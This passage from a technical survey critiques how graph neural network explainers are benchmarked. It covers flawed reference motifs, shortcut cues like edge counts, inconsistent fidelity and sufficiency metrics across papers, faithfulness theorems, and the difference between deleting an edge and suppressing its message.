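BA-Shapes has the second problem. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. It proposes using as the reference the most compact motif that leaves little uncertainty in the trained model's prediction. This would tie the reference to the model, but it could also favour GNNExplainer, which minimises the same kind of uncertainty.

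The third problem affects the scores in GNNX-BENCH, where accuracy is the share of a counterfactual's edges that belong to the reference. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer has an accuracy of 100% and deletes 1.03 edges on average. But most nodes in an attached ring have only two edges, both in the ring, so deleting either one scores 100%. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the older synthetic datasets.

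The accuracy also covers only the counterfactuals that an explainer finds. On Tree-Grid, CF² deletes seven edges and has an accuracy of 14.29%, which is one correct edge in seven. Neither figure has any spread, and CF² found counterfactuals for about 1% of the nodes, so the accuracy may well describe a single counterfactual.

#### Better references

Faber and colleagues still prefer reference explanations to tests that remove part of the graph. Removing either of two interchangeable motifs makes it look unimportant, as with the two nitro groups, and removal also produces graphs unlike those the model was trained on. They propose three new synthetic benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in their code (the last tests negative evidence). In the infection benchmark, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, so the path between the two is the explanation. Gradient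 methods gave mixed results, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did poorly, and no method did well on all three benchmarks.

Agarwal and colleagues took this advice into account in ShapeGGen, the generator in their GraphXAI library. Users can vary the size of the graphs, the distribution of degrees and whether neighbouring nodes tend to share a label, so they can change one property at a time and see which explainers perform worse. SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets that Agarwal and colleagues had modified so that each explanation was unique. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that, although a generator can remove ambiguity from the labels, a trained network may rely on a different rationale from the one in the reference.

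In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) try to ensure that the model uses the reference explanation. They pick nodes that the model labelled wrongly in a citation network or similar graph, connect each one to training nodes that share its true label and retrain the model. If the model now predicts the correct label, the added edges probably caused the change, and a good explainer should find them. This is stronger evidence than a planted motif provides, but it doesn't show that the model needs every added edge, so an explainer that returns only some of them may lose points despite being right. For film reviews, Rathee and colleagues use passages that people marked as reasons, but they treat agreement with these passages as a test of the base model, not the explainer.

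### Two rules with the same accuracy

High accuracy doesn't show that a base model uses the motif. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three architectures on four synthetic datasets, and the best model of each architecture classified every graph correctly. On three of the datasets, including BA-2Motifs, a threshold on the average degree also classifies every graph correctly.

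The reason is easy to see in BA-2Motifs, where every graph has 25 nodes. A graph with a five-node ring has 25 edges, while a graph with a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge across it, has 26. A model can therefore solve the whole dataset by counting edges. For such a model, deleting any of the 26 edges would change "house" to "ring", but only six of them belong to the reference, so a benchmark would mark the other 20 as mistakes.

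Fontanesi and colleagues tested whether any model had learned such a rule. They scored explanations by AUROC, the probability that a random reference node ranks above a random other node, with 0.5 for guessing. They used two references, the planted motif and the nodes with unusually high degree:

| Base model | Explainer | Motif as reference | High-degree nodes as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
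| Graph echo state network | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The graph echo state network passes messages with fixed, untrained weights. It appears to have classified the BA-2Motifs graphs by node degree, while GIN appears to have used the motif. The explainer scores worse on the echo state network under the usual reference, although it may have described that model correctly. The evidence is less clear on the other two datasets, where GIN's scores with Integrated Gradients also rise under the second reference. Fontanesi and colleagues think that gradient methods favour high-degree nodes when the node features carry no information.

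Researchers still use the planted motif as the reference explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide the edges of BA-2Motifs into important and unimportant ones. The paper studies networks that produce their own explanations, but such a network could also count edges.

Villia and colleagues add a third class to BA-2Motifs by removing one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs. Counting edges no longer solves the task completely, because a broken house has as many edges as an intact ring. But removing the edge between a house's square and its triangle leaves a five-node ring, which is the motif of the "ring" class. If the removed edge is random, this happens to one broken house in six. No base model can tell the two classes apart by the motif in those graphs, so a reference explanation based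 on the motif would be wrong.

### When the correct explanation is an absence

A missing edge distinguishes the class of broken motifs, and no subgraph can show a missing edge. The same problem arises when a model classifies a molecule as harmless because it detects no harmful group. Many benchmarks avoid this by scoring explanations only for inputs that contain the motif.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) score both cases in *B-XAIC Dataset*. They sampled 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, and labelled them by explicit rules for seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens. Two are to detect larger patterns, namely indole (a pair of fused rings) and a list of 480 structures called PAINS that cause false positives in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether the molecule has more than four rings and whether any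 ring has more than six atoms.

This avoids a weakness of MUTAG, whose labels come from experiments and may depend on more than the nitro group. It also partly provides what Kosan and colleagues asked for, real datasets with reference explanations, although a rule about boron is much simpler than a biological effect.

If the pattern is present, Proszewska and colleagues use AUROC. If it is absent, they expect every atom to get roughly the same score, and an explainer passes if no score is an outlier, meaning more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the middle half of the scores. The results for a GIN, averaged over tasks, are:

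| Explainer | Scored on | Pattern present (AUROC) | Pattern absent (share passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, a gradient method | atoms | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| GNNExplainer | atoms | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SubgraphX | atoms | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PGExplainer | bonds | 0.72 | 0.02 |

PGExplainer ranks bonds better than any other tested method when a molecule contains the pattern, but it nearly always singles out some bonds when the pattern is absent. A benchmark that tests only molecules with the pattern would not reveal this error.

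However, an explainer can pass the test for absent patterns while highlighting half the molecule. If it gives half the atoms a score of 1 and the rest 0, the interquartile range is 1, so no score counts as an outlier. This may have helped SubgraphX, which returns a set of atoms. The test also assumes that the model treats all atoms alike when the pattern is absent. A trained network may be more sensitive to some atoms than others, and a gradient method that shows this fails the test even though it describes the model accurately.

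Proszewska and colleagues checked whether their models use the reference atoms by replacing those atoms with carbon and measuring F1 for the original labels. F1 fell from 99.97% to 0.18% for halogens and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole. For PAINS it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so that model probably also uses something outside the reference. They did not run this test on the ring tasks, and the base model for large rings is weaker than it seems. GIN's F1 on that task is 93.0% when each class is weighted by its size, but always answering "no" would score about 91.6% because only 5.7% of the molecules have a large ring. When both classes are weighted equally, GIN's F1 is 70%.

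On the four tasks about larger structures, base models with higher F1 tended to have better explanations of atoms, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.93. On the three single-atom tasks, the correlations were close to zero.

### The base model is part of the test

Two benchmarks that use the same molecules but different base models pose different problems to an explainer. In GNNX-BENCH, the base models for graph classification have three layers and take the maximum over all nodes as their readout. The table gives their test accuracy, followed in brackets by RCExplainer's validity where Kosan and colleagues tested its counterfactuals. Both figures are in per cent.

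| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 92.5 (60) | 83.7 (30) | 95.4 (0) | 83.2 (55) |
| Mutagenicity | 87.2 (60) | 86.9 (62) | 89.1 (40) | 87.5 (41) |
| AIDS | 99.9 (9) | 99.7 (90) | 98.0 (7) | 99.0 (14) |
| ogbg-molhiv | 97.3 (10) | 97.2 (20) | 97.3 (44) | 97.3 (80) |
| Proteins | 84.2 (4) | 83.6 (12) | 83.5 (70) | 84.1 (54) |
| IMDB-B | 83.2 (28) | 82.9 (11) | 85.5 (46) | 83.7 (61) |
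| NCI1 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 83.0 |
| Graph-SST2 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| DD | 73.6 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| REDDIT-B | 89.8 | 84.4 | 68.9 | 87.3 |

On the AIDS dataset, RCExplainer changes the prediction for 90% of molecules when the base model is a GAT and 7% when it is a GIN, although both models are at least 98% accurate. On Proteins the order is reversed, with 12% for the GAT and 70% for the GIN. Neither architecture is easier to explain on both datasets, and a model's accuracy doesn't predict how often the explainer can change its prediction.

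The base model can also change which explainer performs best. On MUTAG, RCExplainer has higher validity than CF² with a GCN (60% vs. 10%) but lower validity with a GIN (0% vs. 55%). On IMDB-B, CLEAR has the lowest validity of the three explainers with a GCN (4%) and the highest with a GIN (78%), though it needs hundreds of edits. The main results of GNNX-BENCH use only GCNs, so their ranking of explainers may not hold for other models.

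#### An accuracy of 97% that means little

Only 1,443 of the 41,127 molecules in ogbg-molhiv are active against HIV, so a model that always predicts "inactive" is correct 96.5% of the time. The four base models are less than one percentage point more accurate, which amounts to roughly 30 more correct predictions in a test set of about 4,100 molecules with the same class balance.

A model that predicts "inactive" almost everywhere makes a factual explainer's task too easy, because nearly any fragment is likely to get the same prediction. This may be why the three factual explainers that Kosan and colleagues tried on the dataset had similar sufficiency. A counterfactual explainer's task is harder, since it usually has to change the prediction to a class that the model rarely predicts. RCExplainer does this for 10% of molecules with the GCN but for 80% with GraphSAGE, which has nearly the same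 accuracy. Deleting a few bonds is unlikely to make most inactive molecules active, so the higher figure probably reflects how GraphSAGE responds to damaged molecules more than what makes a molecule active against HIV.

#### An accuracy of 99.9% that may be too easy

The AIDS dataset has 1,600 inactive and 400 active molecules, so always guessing "inactive" would be correct 80% of the time. The base models do far better than that, although the labels concern activity against HIV, which similar networks can barely predict on ogbg-molhiv. The two classes in AIDS therefore probably differ in some simpler way, such as the presence of a particular kind of atom.

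This is only a suspicion, but one could easily test it by checking whether a threshold on a single property separates the classes, as Fontanesi and colleagues did with average degree. If the cue were a kind of atom, deleting bonds would leave it in place, so explainers that only delete edges would have low validity however well they searched. Any fragment containing the atom could also be sufficient. RCExplainer's low validity with three of the base models fits this idea, but its 90% validity with the GAT does not, unless the GAT learned a different cue.

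#### Error bars from twenty molecules

On MUTAG's 19 or 20 test molecules, the gap in accuracy between the GCN and the GIN is less than one molecule.

The published error margins don't show how uncertain these results are. Kosan and colleagues report the equivalent of a validity of 0.60 ± 0.12 for RCExplainer with the GCN. Five groups of four molecules would give exactly this average and spread if the explainer succeeded on two molecules in three of the groups and on three in the other two. The other validity results on MUTAG fit the same pattern. The margin therefore seems to describe how much results vary between groups of four molecules rather than how precisely the test measures validity. A standard 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 20 attempts runs from about 39% to 78%.

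CLEAR's validity of 45% lies well inside that interval. With a second random seed for both explainers, CLEAR scored higher, 45% to 40%, a difference of one molecule.

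## Measuring sufficiency and necessity

Most real datasets have no reference explanation, so benchmarks usually test the sufficiency and necessity of explanations on the base model. Several scores do this, and they can rank the same explanations differently.

### From labels to probabilities

Kosan and colleagues compare predicted labels, so an explanation scores either 0 or 1 on each property. With two classes, a fall in the model's probability for its original prediction from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete change.

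The fidelity scores use the probabilities instead. For a graph $\mathcal{G}$ with explanation $\mathcal{G}_S$ and residual graph $\mathcal{R}$, and with $\hat y$ for the original prediction and $P$ for the base model's probability, they are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^-=\left|P(\hat y\mid\mathcal{G})-P(\hat y\mid\mathcal{G}_S)\right|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+=\left|P(\hat y\mid\mathcal{G})-P(\hat y\mid\mathcal{R})\right|$$

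A good explanation has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. Because Fid− uses the absolute change in probability, it also penalises an explanation that raises the probability of the predicted class. If that probability is 0.70 on the full graph, Fid− penalises a rise to 0.95 as much as a fall to 0.45, although only the fall can change the prediction.

Other versions of fidelity use the true label $y$. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen et al., 2023) defines Fid+ as $|\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y)-\mathbb{1}(\hat y^{\mathcal{R}}=y)|$, where $\hat y^{\mathcal{R}}$ is the prediction on the residual graph. With two classes, this is the same as label-based necessity, because any change in the prediction changes whether it is correct. With three or more classes, Fid+ does not count a change from one wrong class to another.

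Unfaithfulness, which comes from Agarwal and colleagues, compares all the class probabilities at once:

$$\mathrm{Unf}=1-\exp\left(-\mathrm{KL}\left(P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{G})\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{G}_S)\right)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Unfaithfulness is nearly equal to Fid− when the model is almost certain on the full graph, but the two differ when it is unsure. For example, when the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the label changes and Fid− is 0.2, but unfaithfulness is only 0.08. Christiansen and colleagues found a similar case on MUTAG, where one network had an average unfaithfulness of 0.00 but a label-based Fid− of 0.10.

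Tan and colleagues, who introduced CF², score explanations by a probability of sufficiency (PS) and a probability of necessity (PN). With a mask $M$ over the edges,

$$\mathrm{PS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{1}\left(\Phi(A_i\odot M_i)=\Phi(A_i)\right),\qquad \mathrm{PN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{1}\left(\Phi(A_i-A_i\odot M_i)\neq\Phi(A_i)\right)$$

where the node features, which CF² can mask as well, are left out. Despite the names, these are shares of the test set and not probabilities from the model. If every mask weight is 0 or 1, they equal label-based sufficiency and necessity. If the weights are soft, as in the description by Azzolin and colleagues of a metric that multiplies elements by their relevance scores, they test a graph with half-present edges.

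Finally, the characterization score of GraphFramEx combines both properties in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$C=\frac{w_++w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, so an explanation with very poor necessity scores low even if its sufficiency is excellent.

### Five explanations of one prediction

The small graph from the discussion of soft masks shows how much these scores can differ. Node $v$ has neighbours $p$ and $q$, and node $q$ has three outer neighbours. On the full graph, the base model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9997. The table gives scores for five possible explanations, with equal weights in the characterization score.

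| Edges in the explanation | Sufficient | Necessary | Fid− | Fid+ | Unf | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$–$p$ | yes | no | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| $v$–$p$, $v$–$q$ | no | yes | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| $v$–$p$, one outer edge | yes | yes | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| $v$–$q$, all outer edges | yes | no | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| all five | yes | yes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

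$v$–$q$ with the outer edges scores better on Fid− than $v$–$p$ with one outer edge, but worse on Fid+. Together, $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$ have a characterization score $C$ of 0.42, twice that of $v$–$p$ alone, although the pair fails the sufficiency test and $v$–$p$ alone passes it. If we had computed $C$ from labels, both would score 0, because the pair fails the sufficiency test and $v$–$p$ alone fails the necessity test.

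PS and PN can contradict the label-based scores even for a single run of an explainer. The soft mask in the earlier example had weights of 0.9 for $v$–$p$, 0.8 for $v$–$q$ and 0.7 for each outer edge. The model predicts "positive" with probability 0.98 on the masked graph and 0.01 on the graph with the complementary weights (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), so the mask succeeds fully on both PS and PN. If we cut the mask to its top edge, the explanation is no longer necessary, and if we cut it to the top two, it is no longer sufficient.

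The last row is the biggest problem for all these scores, because the whole graph gets the best value in every column but explains nothing. Comparing explanations of equal size, as GNNX-BENCH does for factual explainers, avoids this.

### One name for opposite tests

In the formulas above, Fid+ measures the effect of removing the explanation. Several recent papers use the same name for the effect of keeping only the explanation. *QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) defines Fid+ for a graph in which "only the top-k important nodes" remain. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) refers to "fidelity+ (also called sufficiency)".

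The appendix of *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) describes Fid+ as a measure of both necessity and sufficiency in the same entry. It introduces Fid+ as "the prediction change by removing important nodes", then defines it as "how well the important subgraph preserves the original prediction". The formula is one minus the share of predictions preserved, so a sufficient explanation gets a low value.

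These definitions would be harmless on their own, but the appendix combines them with the usual formula for the characterization score, which then rewards explanations that are neither sufficient nor necessary. In the small graph, the explanation made up of $v$–$p$ and one outer edge passes both tests but would score 0. A single outer edge, which neither preserves the prediction when kept nor changes it when removed, would score 1. The paper's main results use a different score, so the error doesn't affect them, but anyone who copies the formulas into a benchmark would rank explainers backwards.

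*QGShap* has a similar problem. Jena and colleagues define Fid− as the fall in probability after removing the important nodes. They ask for a "low Fid−", explaining that removal should then change the prediction substantially, but under their formula a substantial change gives a high value. They define Fid+ as the probability with only the important nodes minus the probability on the full graph. With two classes, this cannot exceed 0.5, because the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5 on the full graph. They report a Fid+ of 1.00 on a two-class dataset, so the published numbers must come from some other formula.

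A paper can define Fid+ and Fid− correctly and still misinterpret them. Christiansen and colleagues define both scores in the usual way, find that their networks do better on Fid− than on Fid+, and conclude that the networks are better at "necessary, rather than sufficient, explanations". They should have concluded the reverse, because Fid− measures sufficiency and Fid+ measures necessity.

GNNX-BENCH doesn't use the fidelity names, but it applies "sufficiency" to counterfactuals too, where "lower is better since the objective is to flip the class label". Readers therefore need the formula behind a column called Fid+ or sufficiency to know which part of the graph the test removes and whether a high value is good.

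### A divergence and a set of permitted changes

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues show that all these scores have a common form. Each needs a divergence $d$, which measures how much the model's output has changed, and a probability distribution over altered graphs:

$$\mathrm{Suf}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}'\sim p_S}\left[d\left(P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{G}),P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{G}')\right)\right],\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}'\sim p_R}\left[d\left(P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{G}),P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{G}')\right)\right]$$

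Every graph drawn from $p_S$ contains the explanation, and every graph drawn from $p_R$ contains the rest of the input. A good explanation has a low raw Suf and a high raw Nec. Azzolin and colleagues convert these to $\exp(-\mathrm{Suf})$ and $1-\exp(-\mathrm{Nec})$, so that higher is better for both. They define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two converted scores.

For Fid−, $d$ is the change in the predicted class's probability, and $p_S$ always returns the explanation alone. A variant, RFid−, repeatedly deletes a random selection of the edges outside the explanation. Proszewska and Siddharth use the label as the output and sample subgraphs that contain the explanation. Their necessity score instead samples subgraphs that lack at least part of the explanation. Their formula, as written, also allows these subgraphs to lack much of the rest of the graph, so a changed prediction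 may not be due to the missing part of the explanation.

The choice of distribution can matter as much as the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that for any pair of distributions, there are models and graphs for which switching to another pair changes the scores by as much as the range of $d$ allows. The effect is milder in the small graph. For the explanation consisting of $v$–$p$ and one outer edge, unfaithfulness is 0.27 if we delete all other edges and 0.12 if we keep every edge and set the features of the nodes outside the explanation to zero, which is how Agarwal and colleagues defined the score.

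The proposition only shows that such cases exist. For evidence from trained models, Azzolin and colleagues compared three networks that produce their own explanations, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, on a synthetic dataset called Motif2. They measured sufficiency in two ways. One swaps the part outside the explanation for that of another graph and also deletes random edges from it. The other only deletes a fixed number of edges from that part. The table gives the normalised scores in per cent, where higher is better, on test graphs like the training graphs and on graphs from a different distribution:

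| Network | Similar graphs, swap | Similar graphs, deletion | Different graphs, swap | Different graphs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

On similar graphs, LECI leads under the first measure and GSAT under the second. On different graphs, CIGA leads under the first and LECI under the second. The networks that swap ranks are only two or three points apart, with standard deviations of up to nine points over five seeds, so these reversals could be chance. On similar graphs, the gap between CIGA and the others remains under both measures. The experiment is stronger evidence that close rankings are unreliable than that the choice of measure reverses large differences.

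### Extra edges at no cost

A necessity score should fall when an explanation gains edges that the model doesn't use, because those edges make the explanation worse. Common necessity scores don't fall, and Azzolin and colleagues show why with a one-layer base model and a line of nodes $u_1\leftarrow u_2\leftarrow\dots\leftarrow u_n$, in which messages travel towards $u_1$. With one layer, the prediction for $u_1$ depends only on $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the edge between them is the perfect explanation and the entire line is a bad one.

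Fid+ and PN delete the whole explanation. For both explanations, this removes $u_1$'s only neighbour, so the model predicts from $u_1$ alone and the scores are identical. RFid+ deletes each edge of the explanation independently with a fixed probability, say 0.3. It therefore deletes the edge that matters with probability 0.3 however many useless edges the explanation also contains, so it can't distinguish the two explanations either.

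The repair is to delete a fixed number $b$ of edges, drawn at random from the explanation. If the explanation has $m$ edges, of which $r$ matter, the chance of hitting at least one that matters is

$$1-\binom{m-r}{b}\Big/\binom{m}{b}$$

With $r=1$, this is $b/m$. If $b=1$, the perfect explanation of the line graph always loses its important edge, while a ten-edge explanation loses it one time in ten.

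The number $b$ must not depend on the explanation, because deleting a fixed share of the explanation's edges reintroduces the earlier problem. It should not depend on the input graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of which matters, and $b$ is 10% of the graph's edges. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one of the two edges and removes the important one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so it always removes the important one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set $b$ to a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

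They tried this on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping first the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. The normalised scores, again in per cent, were:

| Score | Top 30% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Necessity with a fixed budget | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

RFid+ hardly changes and slightly favours the larger explanation, while the repaired score drops by 20 points. The budget in this experiment was 30% of the average graph, about the size of the smaller explanation, so the test deletes nearly all of the smaller explanation but only about a third of the larger one. The repaired score therefore can't separate explanations that are all smaller than the budget, because it deletes each of them whole.

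This flaw matters more when explainers choose how many edges to return, because they can add useless edges without lowering their ordinary necessity score. If a benchmark requires every explainer to return ten edges, a useless edge takes the place of a useful one, which can lower the score.

### Perfect faithfulness

A perfect explanation can be uninformative, so requiring one is not a good way to avoid these choices. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They prove that, for an injective network, such an explanation contains no information about what the network has learned.

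A network is injective if it never maps different inputs to the same vector. Xu and colleagues designed the GIN with this property in mind. In an injective network, every edge within reach affects the output, so the explanation must include all of them. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the node's full $L$-hop neighbourhood in node classification and the entire graph in graph classification, and one can identify either without inspecting the network's weights.

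The result depends on measuring the output by probabilities. In the small graph, deleting one outer edge lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9997 to 0.993, so an explanation that omits the edge isn't strictly sufficient. If only the label has to stay the same, two edges are enough, as the earlier search for robustly sufficient sets showed. The proof also covers only two-class tasks and deletions. It doesn't apply to networks that discard information, such as the graph classifiers in GNNX-BENCH, whose readout takes the maximum over all nodes.

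Azzolin and colleagues point out that one can settle for an explanation that is faithful enough and much smaller than the graph, which seems the right response to the theorem. The theorem rules out 100% faithfulness as a target, but a benchmark can still compare the faithfulness of two ten-edge explanations. It does have to weigh faithfulness against size, however, and no theorem determines how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller explanation.

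### Explanations that only encode the answer

The theorem does not apply to self-explainable networks, because an extractor first selects a subgraph and a classifier then makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation can still be unrelated to how the network reaches its answer, even though this design should make it faithful.

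Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, where the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, return the green node if there are at least as many red as blue, and return the violet node otherwise. The classifier then only has to translate green and violet into the two labels. The network is always right, but each explanation is a node that is present in every graph and has no bearing on the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a solution of this kind can reach the lowest possible loss for five published designs.

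Such explanations also appear in networks with ordinary training, although Azzolin and colleagues tuned the settings to favour small explanations. To see which scores would catch them, they counted an explanation as rejected if at least one of 50 permitted changes outside it altered the prediction. They compared existing tests with a new one, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

$$\mathrm{EST}=\max_{\mathcal{G}_S\subseteq\mathcal{G}'\subseteq\mathcal{G}}d\left(\Phi(\mathcal{G}),\Phi(\mathcal{G}')\right)$$

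With labels as the output, this is the condition for robust sufficiency from the comparison of subgraphs and edits, applied to a sample of the graphs in between. The rejection rates, in per cent, include:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
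| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SMGNN often highlights the green and violet nodes in the first dataset and background pixels in the digits. Fid− rejects 54% of its explanations on the first dataset, but the standard deviation across seeds is 45 points, so whether it detects the problem depends on the training run. In a separate test on networks that Azzolin and colleagues had trained to give irrelevant explanations, Fid+ rejected 4% to 5% of explanations on MUTAG, while EST rejected 94% to 97%.

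The old scores fail for a reason that also affects ordinary explainers. If we give the network only the green node, the input has equal numbers of red and blue nodes, zero of each, so the network returns the label for green. The green node therefore passes the sufficiency test by default, just as a molecule without bonds can keep its original class.

This comparison favors EST, because EST permits more kinds of change than the other tests and a test that rejected every explanation would score best. Azzolin and colleagues did check that EST accepts explanations containing all the relevant information, and its 2.4% for GSAT on the digits, where GSAT does find the digit, is consistent with this. They acknowledge that EST may reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph is unlike the training data. EST also can't detect padding. GSAT's explanation for a film review is the entire graph,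 so there is nothing outside the explanation to change.

All of this applies only to self-explainable networks. A separate explainer such as GNNExplainer can't encode information for the base model in its explanation, because the base model is already trained and never uses the explanation.

### Random explanations

A Fid− of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random subgraph of the same size might score 0.2 as well. Christiansen and colleagues made this comparison for four self-explainable networks on four datasets, using three scores. They left out two network-dataset pairs in which the network was inaccurate, which left 14 pairs and 42 comparisons. In 15 of these, the random subgraphs did at least as well on average as the network's own explanations. On BBBP, for example, GISST's explanations had an unfaithfulness of 0.22, against 0.15 for random subgraphs.

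In other cases the explanations were clearly better than random subgraphs. On BA-2Motifs, explanations from the network PIGNN+T had a Fid− of 0.21, against 0.57 for random subgraphs. The baseline also helps identify uninformative tests. For the related PIGNN+P on the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes, Fid− and Fid+ were both 0.54 for explanations and random subgraphs alike, with no variation between runs. This would be expected if the network gave the same label to every damaged graph, whatever was missing.

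Nerini and colleagues build the baseline into the score. Their Pertinence takes an explainer's ranking of edges, deletes them in that order and records the model's output $C_{del}(k)$ after each deletion $k$. It does the same for $N$ random orders and counts how often the explainer's order has lowered the output further:

$$\mathrm{Pertinence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left(C_{del}(k)<C_{rand}^{(j)}(k)\right)$$

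$K$ is the explainer's Effective Compactness, the number of deletions until the prediction changes, up to a cap. A random ranking should score about 0.5. The averages for edges were:

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

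On these figures, GNNExplainer's edge rankings are barely better than chance, although its feature rankings score 0.90 in node classification. Nerini and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer and GraphMask perform poorly because they have no access to the model's internals. That can't be the whole reason, since GNNExplainer uses gradients that pass through the model. Pertinence measures the effect of deletion, but GNNExplainer learns which edges to keep, so its edge scores may be poor partly because it is being tested on necessity after optimising for sufficiency.

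A Pertinence of 0.5 is also an unreliable baseline for chance. Pertinence counts a tie as a failure, and Nerini and colleagues warn that frequent ties push scores below 0.5. In the small graph, the three outer edges are interchangeable, so two random orders have the same output after the first deletion 44% of the time. A random ranking therefore beats another one after that deletion with a probability of only 0.28. Even the best possible ranking, which deletes $v$–$q$ and then $v$–$p$, has a Pertinence of 0.85. A ranking that scores a little below 0.5 may thus be better than chance, so it is safer to compare its score with those of random rankings on the same graphs.

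*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same standard in a wider benchmark, where an explanation has to support the prediction "better than random evidence". An equivalent test is easy to run for factual explainers with a fixed number of edges. One draws random subgraphs with that many edges, runs the base model on them and reports their sufficiency and necessity in the same table. If the explainers return connected subgraphs, the random ones should be connected too, or the comparison will partly reward connectedness.

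## What removing an edge does to the model

Every sufficiency or necessity score requires removing edges and running the base model again. An edge can be removed in two ways, which can lead to different predictions. One is to delete the edge from the graph, so that the model computes degrees and attention weights from the smaller graph. The other is to leave the graph as it is and set the message along the edge to zero. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) calls the first structural deletion and the second message-channel suppression.

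### Deleting an edge or suppressing its message

Their example is a node $v$ with three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in a layer that divides each message by the number of neighbours, so each message has a coefficient of 1/3. Structural deletion of the edges from $a$ and $b$ leaves $v$ with one neighbour, which raises the coefficient of $c$'s message to 1. If those edges are suppressed instead, $v$ still has three neighbours and the coefficient stays at 1/3.

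Suppose all three messages are 6. On the intact graph, $v$ receives $2+2+2=6$. After structural deletion it still receives 6, so the two edges appear not to matter. After suppression it receives only 2, so they appear to supply two thirds of the total. Both results are correct. Structural deletion gives what the model computes for a graph without these edges, and suppression measures how much their messages contributed on the original graph.

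If a layer adds up its weighted messages, the difference between the two results for node $v$ after the first layer's addition is

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\left[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\right]\psi_{uv}$$

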